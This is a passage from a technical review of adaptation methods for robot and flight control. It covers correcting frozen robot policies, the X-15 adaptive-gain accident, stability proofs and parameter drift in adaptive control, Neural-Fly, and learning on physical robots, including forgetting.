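RoboAda was tested only in simulation. Related methods have run on hardware, with smaller gains from purely external corrections. When Zhao and colleagues used their filter on a UR5 industrial arm, peg insertion success rose from 20% to 35%.

Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, correct commands using motor temperature, current and voltage, which many servos already report. They train a small network in simulation, and its design guarantees that it leaves commands unchanged when all readings are normal. On a low-cost arm with a hot shoulder joint, success rose from 75% to 85%. With the wrist hot as well, it rose from 70% to 85%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gains are two and three extra successes. In simulation, the correction sometimes made performance worse under low voltage,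 and one small policy's success at lifting a cube fell from 45% to 40%.

The largest hardware gains came from a method that works partly inside the policy. Lee and colleagues add 2.8 million trainable weights to π0's action expert, 0.085% of the total, and leave the original weights frozen. After each chunk of actions, the software compares commanded with actual motion, and periodically trains the added weights to compensate for the difference in advance. They tested a new arm and one of the same model that had been used for a year. Averaged over four tasks, π0's success rose from 40% to 72% on the new arm and from 38% to 71% on the old one. The mismatch between command and motion was nearly the same on both, 33% and 35%, so the year of wear cannot have caused most of it.

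On one task they also tried a disturbance observer, a standard external correction that estimates the error at each joint and subtracts it. The observer raised the success rate of π0.5 from 48% to 56% (14 of 25 attempts), while the added weights raised it to 84% (21 of 25). This suggests that the right compensation depends partly on the camera image, which the observer does not use. The result does not show that every external correction is inferior, because the observer could shift a target by at most 0.05 radians and nobody has run RoboAda on these arms.

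### Warp learns its correction by trial and error

Unlike RoboAda, *Warp* needs practice under the new conditions and a reward to train its adapter. The formula from the first section becomes a = T(z, c), where z is the action the frozen policy proposes and c is the current context. For each dimension of the action, T is a smooth rising curve made of four or eight pieces, and a small network sets its shape from c. Because the curve always rises, a larger proposed action stays larger after the transformation. The curve can stretch strong pushes and leave gentle ones almost alone, which a fixed offset or multiplier cannot do. In simulation, the curve starts as a straight line that returns z unchanged.

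Warp counts as test-time adaptation, but it is closer to learning than RoboAda is. Warp's curve-setting network is trained over many attempts at the task, and its parameters last until somebody retrains or removes them. RoboAda estimates its few numbers afresh in each episode, using a formula that the developers chose.

The simulated tests used four tasks, each with one physical change, and allowed up to two million steps of practice. One group of adapters trained with evolution strategies, which test many random variations of the parameters and move towards those that score well. Another group trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

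| Task and change | Frozen policy | Offset only, evolution | Warp, evolution | Scale and offset, PPO | Warp, PPO | Whole policy retrained, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube, 500 times heavier | 13.4% | 96.4% | 99.4% | 91.0% | 97.5% | 74.1% |
| Push a T-shaped block, 5 times heavier | 31.6% | 32.3% | 69.3% | 57.4% | 51.5% | 63.8% |
| Lift a peg upright, twice as heavy | 32.4% | 32.2% | 98.6% | 81.6% | 87.3% | 87.2% |
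| Insert a peg, half the clearance | 59.6% | 63.3% | 71.0% | 63.1% | 57.8% | 60.7% |

Warp scored highest on every task when trained with evolution strategies. When trained with PPO, it lost its advantage on two of the tasks, and on peg insertion it scored slightly below the uncorrected policy. The choice of training algorithm can therefore matter as much as the form of the correction.

The physical test used an SO101, a low-cost robot arm, to insert a peg with 2 mm of clearance. The adapter started from 20 recorded successes and practised for 50 episodes. The frozen policy succeeded in 45% of 20 trials and Warp in 70%, but the 95% confidence intervals, about 23% to 68% and 46% to 88%, overlap considerably. A residual adapter, which learns a correction to add to the policy's action, reached 65% after the same practice, one success fewer than Warp. Warp was faster, with a median of 3.25 seconds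 per successful insertion against 4.65.

The frozen policy in these experiments was a small one trained in simulation, so they do not show how Warp would work on a VLA. Residual adapters have reached that scale. *BORA* (2026) adds a small network's output to the action chunk of a frozen VLA that controls a dexterous hand:

A_final = A_base + λ·π_res

The factor λ limits the size of the correction, and π_res learns from the robot's own attempts and from human interventions. A learned residual can still be wrong sometimes, so *CereVLA* (2026) adds a check that estimates the consequences of each correction and suppresses those likely to do harm.

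### What a correction from outside cannot repair

Accurate execution does not help if the plan is wrong. *RoboAda* does not aim to handle changes of scene, camera or instruction, and on benchmarks that alter only these, its success stays within 3.2 points of the frozen policy's. In a harder test, the simulator changed the scene as the gripper neared an object, on top of a physical change such as delay or friction. When the target moved, RoboAda raised average success over the five policies only from 5.6% to 15.4%. Over all eight kinds of scene change, it raised the average from 13.5% to 35.6%. *VLA-Corrector* instead replaces outdated plans by interrupting a chunk and making the policy plan again when the camera images drift from what was expected.

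Failures with unseen objects are harder to attribute to either recognition or execution. Lee and colleagues tested one arm on bowls and plates in colours and materials missing from its demonstrations, and π0.5 succeeded in 16% of attempts. With the added weights it succeeded in 64%, although these weights train only on motion errors and get no information about what a bowl is. Much of what looked like a recognition problem was therefore an execution problem. The same system succeeded in 84% of attempts with familiar objects, and the remaining gap of 20 points may reflect the unfamiliar appearance.

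A missing skill can look like poor execution too. Zhao and colleagues tested three small policies in simulation with a mismatched controller. One never placed a sphere without the filter but succeeded in 40% of attempts with it, so it must already have had most of the skill. On peg insertion, all three scored zero without the filter and between 2% and 11% with it. The filter also lowered one policy's success rate on the sphere task from 15% to 6%. *Warp* states that its adapter can refine competent behaviour but cannot rescue a fundamentally incorrect policy.

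Motor limits also restrict what RoboAda can correct. If an arm responds at half strength and the plan already calls for the largest permitted command, the software cannot double the command to compensate. With objects 200 times heavier than normal, RoboAda raised Cosmos Policy's success only from 36.8% to 45.0%. On changes fully described by a scaling, an offset and a delay, even a controller given the exact values succeeded in only 82.9% of episodes, compared with 77.9% for RoboAda.

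An arm pressing against an obstacle moves less than commanded, as a weak arm does, so the loop could respond by pushing harder. In a second simulator, with a two-armed robot, the developers discard any step on which an arm was commanded to move but did not. That rule does not cover an arm that moves a little while pushing something. There is also no proof that RoboAda's combined loop of policy, estimate and correction stays stable. Zhao and colleagues prove that their filter's tracking error stays bounded, but only by assuming that the policy's command is fixed.

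## Adaptive flight control: changing a few parameters in the air

Aircraft engineers have worked since the 1950s to keep self-correcting control loops like RoboAda's stable. In that time they have had a fatal accident and developed a large body of theory.

A basic flight controller compares the aircraft's rotation with the rotation the pilot asked for and moves the control surfaces in proportion to the difference. This proportion is called the gain. The aircraft responds sluggishly and keeps wobbling after a disturbance if the gain is too low, and it oscillates because the controller overcorrects if the gain is too high. The best value depends on how hard the air pushes on the surfaces, which changes with speed and altitude. Adaptive flight control adjusts the gain, or a few numbers like it, during the flight and keeps the rest of the controller fixed.

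### The X-15's self-adjusting gain

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 released it at about 14 km, and it reached altitudes as high as 108 km and speeds of more than six times the speed of sound. At the highest altitudes its control surfaces had almost no air to push against, but they quickly became effective again during re-entry. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the gains. The third had a Honeywell controller, the MH-96, that set its own gains.

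According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised its gain until the control loop began to tremble on the verge of instability. The trembling had a known frequency, so a filter could isolate it. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the signal that drove the gain as

y = |G(δ)| − k_set

where δ is the controller's output, G is the filter and k_set is the permitted amount of trembling. When y was negative the gain rose, and when y was positive it fell.

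This method didn't need measurements of speed or altitude, or an accurate model of the aircraft. On the X-15 simulator, engineers changed the aerodynamics until the aircraft was impossible to fly unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96. Pilots rated the system clearly better than fixed gains outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. They rated the two about the same in the rest of the flight, since a pilot moves the stick until the aircraft does what he wants. The system had two lasting failures in 65 flights.

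Its weakness was that the filter also let through other signals. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and stick movements all contain some of the trembling frequency, and they often pushed the gain below its best value. Thompson and Welsh (1970) report in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the gain was usually off target, but that this rarely mattered because the aircraft flew acceptably even at the minimum gain.

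A gain that was too high was more dangerous. A large command could saturate the electronics, pushing the signal to its upper limit and erasing the small trembling on top of it. When the system detected no trembling, it raised the gain past the point of instability. This happened on two flights, and each time the pilot briefly lost control in roll. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so the pitch oscillation left no movement for roll.

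### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams left the B-52 at 10:30:07 for a flight to an altitude of about 76 km. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in a wing-tip pod began to arc. This caused an electrical disturbance that lasted almost three minutes and affected the instruments and flight controls. The programme had not required environmental tests for experimental equipment of this kind.

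The MH-96 responded to the noise as it would to trembling, by lowering the gain. In thick air that would have made little difference, but the MH-96 also used the gain to control the small rockets that turn the aircraft in space. A high gain normally meant thin air, so the rockets came on when the average gain rose above 90% and went off when it dropped below 60%. Thompson and Welsh show that, with noise holding the gain down, the rockets stayed off for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere. No light or dial showed Adams that the rockets were off. They happened to come back on just before each manoeuvre he had to perform, so the aircraft seemed to respond normally.

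During a planned rocking of the wings, the nose began to drift slowly to the right. About three minutes after launch, Adams switched to a second stick that fired the rockets directly, and with it he turned the aircraft further off course. Earlier in the flight, he had switched his main attitude display to the less familiar of its two modes. Barshi and colleagues found his inputs fitted the normal mode, which suggests he was misreading the needles. Thompson and Welsh also think he misread the display, and add that the automatic rockets would have resisted the turn if they had been working. By the time the aircraft had descended to 73 km, it was flying sideways, and it entered a spin.

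The official investigators and others speculated that Adams was prone to spatial disorientation, a false sense of the body's position or motion. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experiments. Their finding does not cover the descent, but the misread display is enough to explain his control inputs there. Adams also had a very heavy workload, and ground controllers assured him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin.

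In the spin, large commands and fast rotation masked the trembling, and the gains climbed to their maximum. The aircraft recovered after three turns, at about 37 km, and went into an upside-down dive at nearly five times the speed of sound. As the air thickened, the control surfaces became more powerful and the gain should have come down, but it stayed at its maximum. At 10:34:37 the pitch loop became unstable. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees a second, completing a full cycle about every 1.5 seconds. This left Adams without effective control in pitch or roll. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up.

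The adaptive gain contributed twice to the accident, which began with the arcing motor. Early in the flight, the gain turned electrical noise into a loss of rocket control. Adams then misread the display, and at the end the gain drove the oscillation that tore the aircraft apart. Barshi and colleagues believe the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he changed sticks, as he was supposed to. They also think the flight could very likely have been recovered if the ground had aborted it at the first signs of trouble. Thompson and Welsh do not blame the loss on adaptation alone, but they do not excuse it either, because the concept was supposed to cope with such practical complications. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the only aerospace accident to have killed crew aboard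 a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

### A minimal controller and its proof

The MH-96 came before the theory that could have analysed it. From the 1970s, control theorists designed adaptive rules together with proofs of stability, and a very small example contains the main idea. Let x be an error, such as unwanted rotation, that changes according to

x' = ax + u

Here x' is the rate of change of x, u is the control and a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, the error grows when left alone. The control is u = −kx, where k is the gain, so x' = (a − k)x and the error dies away once k exceeds a. Since nobody knows a, the gain rises for as long as any error remains:

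k' = γx²

The constant γ sets the speed of adaptation. To prove that this works, choose any positive margin m and let k* = a + m, a gain that would certainly be high enough. Then define

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

V measures how far the system is from having no error and a gain of k*. Its rate of change is

V' = xx' + (k − k*)k'/γ = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = −mx²

The update is γx² because that choice makes the two terms in k cancel. Since V never increases, neither the error nor the gain can grow without limit. V cannot fall below zero, so the sum of mx² over all time is finite and x approaches zero. The controller never uses a, m or k*, which appear only in the proof.

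With a = 1, γ = 10, an initial error of 1 and the gain k starting at zero, the error first grows by about 5%. It shrinks once k passes 1, and k settles at 1 + √11, or about 4.3. The proof guarantees that the error goes to zero, but not that the gain settles at any particular value. With an initial error of 8, for example, the gain would settle at about 26.

### Parameter drift

Real sensors are noisy, and because the rule squares the measured error, noise can raise the gain but never lower it. Suppose the true error is practically zero and the sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The measured x² then averages 0.01, and with γ = 10 the gain rises by about 0.1 per second, or 360 per hour.

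This is called parameter drift. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes it as a form of wind-up, because an adaptive controller is a nonlinear relative of integral action. Ordinary integral action, like the robot arm's offset b in the first section, can move in either direction, so random noise largely averages out. Here the noise always pushes the same way. (In the X-15 it also pushed one way, but downwards, because the MH-96 treated a strong signal as a reason to reduce the gain.)

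In the equations a large gain does no harm, since x' = (a − k)x only becomes more stable as k grows. A real actuator, however, takes time to respond. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues analyse this case in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013). They place a second-order lag, with natural frequency ω and damping ratio ζ, between the command and the plant, which is the control engineer's word for the system under control. With a fixed gain, the loop is then stable only if

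a < k < a + (2ζω − a)(1 − 2ζa/ω)

For example, an actuator with ω = 15 radians a second and ζ = 1 needs about 0.4 seconds to complete a step. With a = 1, the gain has to stay between 1 and about 26. If it starts at 4.3 and drifts up by 0.1 a second, it crosses the upper limit in under four minutes. The loop then oscillates about 2.2 times a second. At that frequency, the plant and the actuator together delay the response by half a cycle, so each correction reinforces the motion it was meant to oppose. The oscillation increases x², which makes the gain rise faster.

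### Rohrs's counterexample

Control theorists use the term "unmodelled dynamics" for fast behaviour that a design leaves out, such as the actuator's lag. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) cites papers from 1979 to 1983 in which unmodelled dynamics or special kinds of disturbance made adaptive controllers unstable. The best known, by Rohrs and colleagues, used a system like the example above, with a simple first-order plant joined to fast dynamics that the controller's designer had neglected.

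The earlier proofs were correct, but they assumed what *Adaptive Control* calls the ideal case, in which the designer knows the delay, an upper bound on the plant's complexity and the direction in which the control acts. Every physical machine violates such assumptions to some degree. The counterexample showed that a small violation can make the system unstable, where engineers might have expected only slightly worse performance.

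Designers responded by modifying the update rule. One modification is a dead zone, which stops adaptation while the measured error is small enough to be noise. In the example, a threshold of three standard deviations, or 0.3, reduces the drift by about 97%, to roughly 10 an hour. Some drift remains because random noise occasionally exceeds any threshold. The dead zone also prevents adaptation to real errors smaller than 0.3.

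Leakage makes the gain decay slowly:

k' = γx² − λk

If λ is 0.01 per second, the noise in the example holds the gain at about 10, well below the limit of 26. But with a very quiet sensor, the gain decays until it drops below a, the error starts to grow, and the gain rises again. The system eventually settles with a permanent error of about 0.03. Leakage therefore keeps the gain bounded, but the error is no longer guaranteed to vanish.

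Projection keeps the gain inside a fixed range, usually by slowing the update as the gain nears the edge and stopping it there. Hussain and colleagues prove that a controller with projection keeps every signal bounded for any pilot command and for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's. The designer has to know enough to choose the range. If a lies between −2 and 2 and the desired margin is 1, the upper bound must exceed 3 to control the worst plant, and with the actuator described above, it must stay below about 22. The theorem guarantees that the error remains finite, but not that it is small.

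The MH-96 also had upper and lower limits on its gain, but they did not save the aircraft. A maximum that suited the thin air at 80 km was far too high in thick air. Fixed limits protect a system only if a single range is safe in all the conditions the system will encounter.

Dydek and colleagues address the saturation problem differently, with a controller that calculates how much of the error comes from actuators that have hit their limits and adapts only to the rest. They simulated the X-15 with a reconstructed MH-96 and a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off heading, spun and dived, roughly as the real one had. With their controller in place of the MH-96, it completed the manoeuvre.

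The simulation does not support Dydek and colleagues' conclusion that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller. They used the 80% loss to represent the electrical disturbance, but according to NASA's flight records, the trouble came from noise in the gain circuit and rockets that switched off. Their simulated pilot was also a simple automatic controller that could not misread a display. The simulation does show that a controller backed by a proof can handle a sudden actuator failure that the MH-96 could not.

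Unmodelled dynamics remain hard to handle. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* rates them and time delays as considerably more difficult than bounded disturbances or slowly changing parameters. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that when the analysis includes unmodelled dynamics and limits on states and inputs, the guarantees are no longer global and hold only from some starting conditions. Hussain and colleagues' result is global, but it covers a single state variable and a restricted class of unmodelled dynamics.

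### Neural-Fly: learned features, adapted coefficients

The one-line controller has a single unknown number. The force of wind on a drone is more complicated because it depends on the drone's speed, its tilt and how fast its propellers are turning. Adaptive control traditionally represents such a force as a weighted sum of known functions, called features, and adjusts only the weights. Choosing the features is difficult. Physical formulas take expert effort and are often inaccurate, while a large collection of random functions slows adaptation because most of them are irrelevant.

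O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, trained a neural network to supply the features. The estimated force is

f̂ = φ(x)â

where φ is the output of the network for the drone's current state x, and â is a short list of coefficients. The network's own weights are frozen during flight and only â changes, so in the terms used here this is test-time adaptation.

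The training data came from 12 minutes of flight in a wind tunnel at the California Institute of Technology, two minutes in each of six wind conditions. The team used the recorded motion to calculate the force that the standard flight model did not account for. They then trained one network on all six winds but fitted separate coefficients for each, so that the network had to learn what the winds have in common.

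A drone leans into a strong wind, so the network could learn from the training data to recognise the wind from the tilt, for example, and memorise a separate answer for each condition. To prevent this, the team trained a second network to identify the wind from the first network's features, and trained the first to produce features that made this impossible. They also limited how sharply the features can change when the state changes slightly, which the stability proof requires.

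In flight, the coefficients follow the rule

â' = −λâ − PφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀs

The first term is leakage. In the second, y is the aerodynamic force inferred from the drone's measured motion, so φâ − y is the error in the predicted force. R reflects how noisy y is. In the last term, s combines the errors in position and velocity. P determines how fast each coefficient changes and is also updated in flight. If x is both the only feature and the tracking error, and P is the constant γ, the last term becomes γx², which is the update of the one-line controller.

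Adaptation is faster when the controller uses both tracking error and prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and measured force. A drone hovering exactly on target has no tracking error to learn from, but it can still compare the two forces.

### What the theorem covers

The proof again combines the squared tracking error with the squared error in the coefficients. It assumes that the true force equals φa plus a bounded remainder, where a is the ideal set of coefficients for the current wind. It also assumes bounds on the measurement noise, on a and its rate of change, and on the planned path and its derivatives. Under these assumptions, both errors shrink exponentially until they are inside a ball around zero. The ball is larger if the network's features are poor, the sensors are noisy or the wind changes quickly. Leakage also enlarges it, for the same reason that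 it left a small permanent error in the one-line controller.

Many older proofs of exponential stability required persistent excitation, meaning that the aircraft must keep moving in ways that reveal every coefficient. A drone in steady hover provides little information about a coefficient that matters only in fast turns, so a designer who needs the guarantee has to add deliberate motion. O'Connell and colleagues prove exponential stability without this condition.

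The theorem does not determine whether the ball is centimetres or metres wide for a given drone, so its size has to be measured in flight tests. Neural-Fly also sends its commands through the standard attitude controller of PX4, a widely used autopilot. The delay in that inner loop is neglected dynamics, like the actuator lag above, so the bounded remainder would have to include its effect.

Larger networks do not necessarily strengthen such guarantees. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves, for a different adaptive controller, that tracking stays stable as long as the unmodelled part of the dynamics is below a threshold. A deeper or wider network may leave less of the dynamics unmodelled, but its output can also change more sharply with its input, which lowers the threshold. Neural-Fly's training limits this sharpness, which may reduce accuracy.

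### Tracking errors in wind

O'Connell and colleagues flew the drone along demanding paths in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second (43.6 km/h). They compared Neural-Fly with three other controllers and reported the average reduction in tracking error.

| Compared with | How it handles wind | Reduction in error with Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear tracking controller | No aerodynamic model that adapts to the wind | 66% |
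| L1 adaptive control | Estimates the total unexplained force directly | 42% |
| Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion | Estimates the total unexplained force directly | 35% |

Neural-Fly's error was still about two thirds that of the best of the three. To find the source of the improvement, the team also flew their adaptation law with a constant in place of the network's learned features. That version performed about as well as the two direct estimators, so most of Neural-Fly's advantage over them comes from the learned features and little from the new update law alone.

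Features let a controller predict a changing force without changing its coefficients. Suppose the unexplained force on a drone is drag, equal to a coefficient times the airspeed, and the drone flies back and forth. The force reverses with every turn, so a controller that estimates the force directly lags behind each time. Filtering the estimate less reduces the lag but lets more noise through. If the controller uses airspeed as a feature, the predicted force reverses as soon as the airspeed does, and the coefficient has to change only when the wind changes.

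O'Connell and colleagues argue against adapting the whole network in flight, although it would be more flexible. The drone's computer cannot retrain a full network as fast as the control loop runs, about 100 times a second, and they argue that changing all the weights could produce unpredictable outputs that destabilise the aircraft. Updating only a handful of linear coefficients is quick and makes the proof possible.

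The drone also flew through gates only slightly wider than itself, in both steady and changing wind. It coped with wind conditions absent from the training data and flew outdoors using only its onboard sensors. When the team replaced the features with ones learned from flights of a different drone, performance fell only slightly. So the features do not depend closely on one airframe, but the coefficients can only combine effects that the network has learned to represent. A broken propeller produces different kinds of forces, which would be part of the theorem's remainder.

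## Learning on the robot itself: new skills and forgotten ones

Neural-Fly corrects movements that a drone can already make. A robot that needs a new movement has to change its weights or store something new. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the robot repeatedly acts, receives a reward, and changes its weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely. RMA used this method in simulation, where a fall does no damage. On a physical robot, each attempt takes real time and may break something.

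### Twenty minutes to walk

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a Unitree A1, the same model of robot used in RMA, to walk in about 20,000 steps of real experience. RMA used 60,000 times as many steps, but its result was much broader. Smith and colleagues started training from random weights, but they had already tuned the set-up in simulation.

Their algorithm, DroQ, is a variant of soft actor-critic (SAC) and trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy. The critic, Q, estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes action a in state s. After each step, training moves that estimate towards

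r + γQ(s', a')

where r is the reward just received, s' and a' are the next state and action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. Suppose the critic valued a step at 48, the robot then earned a reward of 0.6, and the critic values the next step at 50. With γ at 0.99 the target is 50.1, so training raises the estimate of 48. The actor then shifts towards actions that the critic rates more highly.

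The critic can learn from old steps as well as new ones, so a computer can reuse each second of walking many times. Smith and colleagues fitted 20 critic updates and one actor update into the 0.05 seconds between commands. A critic updated this often on so little data tends to overestimate the value of actions. DroQ counters this with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and layer normalisation, which keeps the network's internal signals at a steady scale. In simulation, several remedies worked about equally well, and Smith and colleagues credit careful implementation more than any one remedy.

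The reward was 1 when the robot moved forward at between one and two times the target speed, 0.5 when it stood still, and 0 when it walked backwards at the target speed. Turning reduced the reward slightly. An early version of the reward measured speed along the direction the robot's body was facing. The robot learned to dive forward, since a fall onto its head counted as fast forward motion. Measuring speed along the ground fixed this. Outdoors, an on-board estimator calculated the speed from acceleration and leg movement. Its estimates were consistently too low, but the robot learned anyway.

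An attempt ended when the body tilted by more than 30 degrees. A second learned policy, from an earlier project, then stood the robot up. When the robot reached the edge of the training area, a person picked it up and turned it round. The software detected that no foot was touching the ground, set the reward to zero and continued training. The team also restricted the joint targets to a narrow range around a default pose. Without this limit, the simulated robot made no progress. On the real robot, a default pose with more bend in the legs reduced failures.

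The robot trained for about 20 minutes on each of five surfaces: flat foam tiles, a 5 cm memory-foam mattress, bark mulch about 30 cm deep, a lawn, and a sloping trail with roots and pebbles. Only the foam tiles had repeated runs, and the robot learned to walk in all four of them. It shuffled backwards at first, inched forward after five minutes, and took large but unstable steps after ten. After fifteen minutes it had settled on a more cautious walk that kept it upright. On the mattress it needed about five minutes to get out of the hollow it had sunk into. In the mulch it learned to kick up its front feet and dig its way forward. Each run started from scratch, so the experiment measures how fast the robot learned but not how much it remembered from one surface to the next.

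The computation ran on a laptop with one graphics processor, an Nvidia RTX 2070. Since the laptop was not part of the A1, this was learning on a physical robot but not strictly on-device learning. The robot needed 20 commands a second. A version of the software written in PyTorch, a common programming library, could keep up with only 7.5, while the final version could have kept up with 120.

### DayDreamer's imagined practice

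In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) set the A1 a harder problem. The robot started on its back and had no reset policy. Their method learns a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will sense next and what reward it will receive. The policy then trains on predicted sequences of up to 16 steps, so a little real movement provides a lot of training.

The reward had five stages (upright body, hips, shoulders, knees, forward speed), and each counted only after the earlier ones were at least 70% satisfied. The robot rolled off its back within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after an hour. People moved it away from the edge of the area but did not change its posture. The team then started knocking it over with a pole, and within ten minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones.

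In the same hour, standard SAC learned only to roll over. This is consistent with the 20-minute result, because Smith and colleagues used a faster-learning variant, started the robot on its feet and narrowed its range of movement. The A1 result also comes from a single training run.

Learning from camera images took longer. A UR5 industrial arm moving balls between two bins needed eight hours to reach 2.5 objects a minute, and it barely improved in the first two hours. It earned 1 point for grasping a ball, lost 1 for dropping it in the same bin and earned 10 for dropping it in the other. Wu and colleagues trained the policy on batches of about 16,000 imagined states on one graphics processor. The A1's own computer struggled even with RMA's small networks, so the learning presumably ran on a separate machine.

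### Practising only the weak steps

More recent work often starts from a policy that can already do most of a task. If a task has three steps with success rates of 95%, 95% and 40%, the robot completes it about 36% of the time. Improving only the last step to 90% raises that to 81%. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning in a system called PARTS, which keeps a VLA policy, π0.5, frozen and trains a small network to make bounded corrections for each weak step, using a reward for that step alone.

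One task was to sort ten LEGO bricks into bins within a time limit. The base policy had trained on larger bricks and often failed to close the gripper far enough, so the corrections changed only the gripper opening. After 17 minutes of practice, the share of bricks sorted in time rose from 54% to 82%. The second task was to unplug a cable and insert it elsewhere, and 29 minutes of practice raised success from 10 to 19 of 20 trials. Inserting two earbuds into a charging case was much harder. The paper's main result for the two-armed robot is a rise from 32% to 61%, which appears to be an average of the earbud success rate and the LEGO score. If so, earbud success rose from about 10% to 40%.

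The practice times exclude physical resets and pauses for computing, and people did a lot of work beforehand. For the cable task, they recorded 100 demonstrations to train the base policy. They also identified the weak steps and specified where each one starts, what the corrections may change and what counts as success. AI coding agents turned these specifications into programs that start an attempt, score it and prepare the next. People did not steer the robot during practice, but they checked the earbud scores, because a seated earbud and one resting on the case look alike. They also pulled out seated earbuds, because the robot could not. Su and colleagues do not say which computer did the training.

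Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, leave the policy's actions uncorrected and learn to choose among them. In their method, Q-Planning, a frozen policy proposes several action chunks, a critic with about a billion weights scores each one, and the robot executes a weighted average:

weight of chunk n ∝ exp(Q_n / λ)

With λ at 0.2, two chunks scored 0.8 and 0.4 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Only the critic learns from the robot's attempts. This lets the system use failures, which a policy trained by imitation cannot do because it would learn to copy them. After five rounds, the success rate rose from 40% to 90% for stacking cups and from 25% to 80% for inserting a wallet. Retraining the policy on its own successful attempts reached only 55% and 30%.

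Giridhar and colleagues report no human intervention in this loop. That probably means nobody corrected the robot or gave new demonstrations, since a person or a machine still has to unstack the cups. For their simulated benchmarks, they trained the first version of the critic on four Nvidia H200 data-centre processors.

| System | Real practice | What learns | Where the computing ran | Human help |
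|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 20 minutes per surface | The whole policy | A laptop | Turning the robot round |
| Wu and colleagues | 1 hour (A1), 8 hours (UR5) | Policy and world model | One graphics processor, presumably separate from the robot | Moving the A1 back from the edge |
| Su and colleagues | 17 minutes (LEGO), 29 minutes (cable) | Small correction networks | Not stated | Demonstrations, task specifications, some scoring and resets |
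| Giridhar and colleagues | Five rounds of 20 attempts per task | The critic | Data-centre processors for the initial simulated training | Demonstrations beforehand; no reported intervention in the loop |

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Both 2026 systems keep the large policy frozen. Su and colleagues also tested EXPO-FT, which updates π0.5's own weights. After the same 29 minutes on the cable task, the robot succeeded in 4 of 20 trials, compared with 10 before any practice. It sometimes failed at unplugging, which it had previously done reliably. Losing an old skill after training is consistent with catastrophic forgetting, but the samples are small enough that chance could explain part of the drop. The test also left out the human corrections that EXPO-FT normally relies on.

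A model with two weights can show how forgetting happens. Suppose a gripper's force in newtons is w₁ + w₂g, where g is 1 for a glass and 0 for a tin. The robot first trains on glasses, which need 2 newtons. Both weights start at zero, and training raises each to 1. Then the robot trains on tins, which need 6 newtons. Since w₂ has no effect on tins, only w₁ changes, from 1 to 6, and the next glass gets 7 newtons and breaks. Weights of 6 and −4 would handle both objects, so the network could have learned both skills. It lost the first because training on tins alone didn't penalise errors on glasses. Mixing stored glass examples into the later training, known as replay, would lead to the right weights, but the robot has to keep the old data.

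Backward transfer measures the damage. Let R_{i,j} be the success rate on task j after training on task i. With two tasks,

backward transfer = R_{2,1} − R_{1,1}

If the robot could pick up 90% of glasses before it trained on tins and 60% afterwards, backward transfer is −30 percentage points. A positive value would mean training on tins had improved its handling of glasses. With more tasks, backward transfer is the average change over all the earlier ones.

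Loss of plasticity is a reduced ability to learn. Suppose a fresh network reaches 85% on tins after an hour of training, while one already trained on glasses reaches only 70%. The second network has lost plasticity, even if it still handles glasses perfectly. The effect usually builds up over many tasks, partly because some units stop responding to any input and training no longer changes them.

Freezing every weight prevents both forgetting and learning, so any robot that learns in service needs a compromise. Nguyen and colleagues define the goal as the robot's total usefulness over its life, minus penalties for losing competence and for changing faster than anyone can verify. They also argue that some forgetting is necessary in a changing environment. For example, a robot should stop reaching for a cupboard's old position after the cupboard has moved. Nguyen and colleagues find that developers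 increasingly put changes after deployment into small, reversible modules and leave the main weights alone.

### A memory of skills beside frozen networks

In *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026) take this separation furthest. They freeze every trained network before the robot goes into service and store all later learning in a memory of "competence capsules". Each capsule contains a code for the situation in which it applies, a correction to the frozen policy's action, and a recorded movement with the 3D positions of points on the object. Most of the team work at Skylark Labs, which developed the system.

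To reuse a capsule, the software finds the rotation and shift that best line up the stored points with the current ones, then applies both to the recorded movement. If the cup is 20 cm further left and turned by 90 degrees, the whole movement shifts and turns with it. The robot executes the adjusted movement only if it passes checks for collisions, reach and joint limits.

The robot writes a new capsule when the frozen policy's confidence has dropped, the situation lies near the edge of what the closest capsule covers, and sensors confirm that the movement succeeded anyway. The next attempt can start from this example, so the robot can gradually handle a wider range of situations. Writing a capsule takes one pass through the network and one entry in memory, with no gradient calculation.

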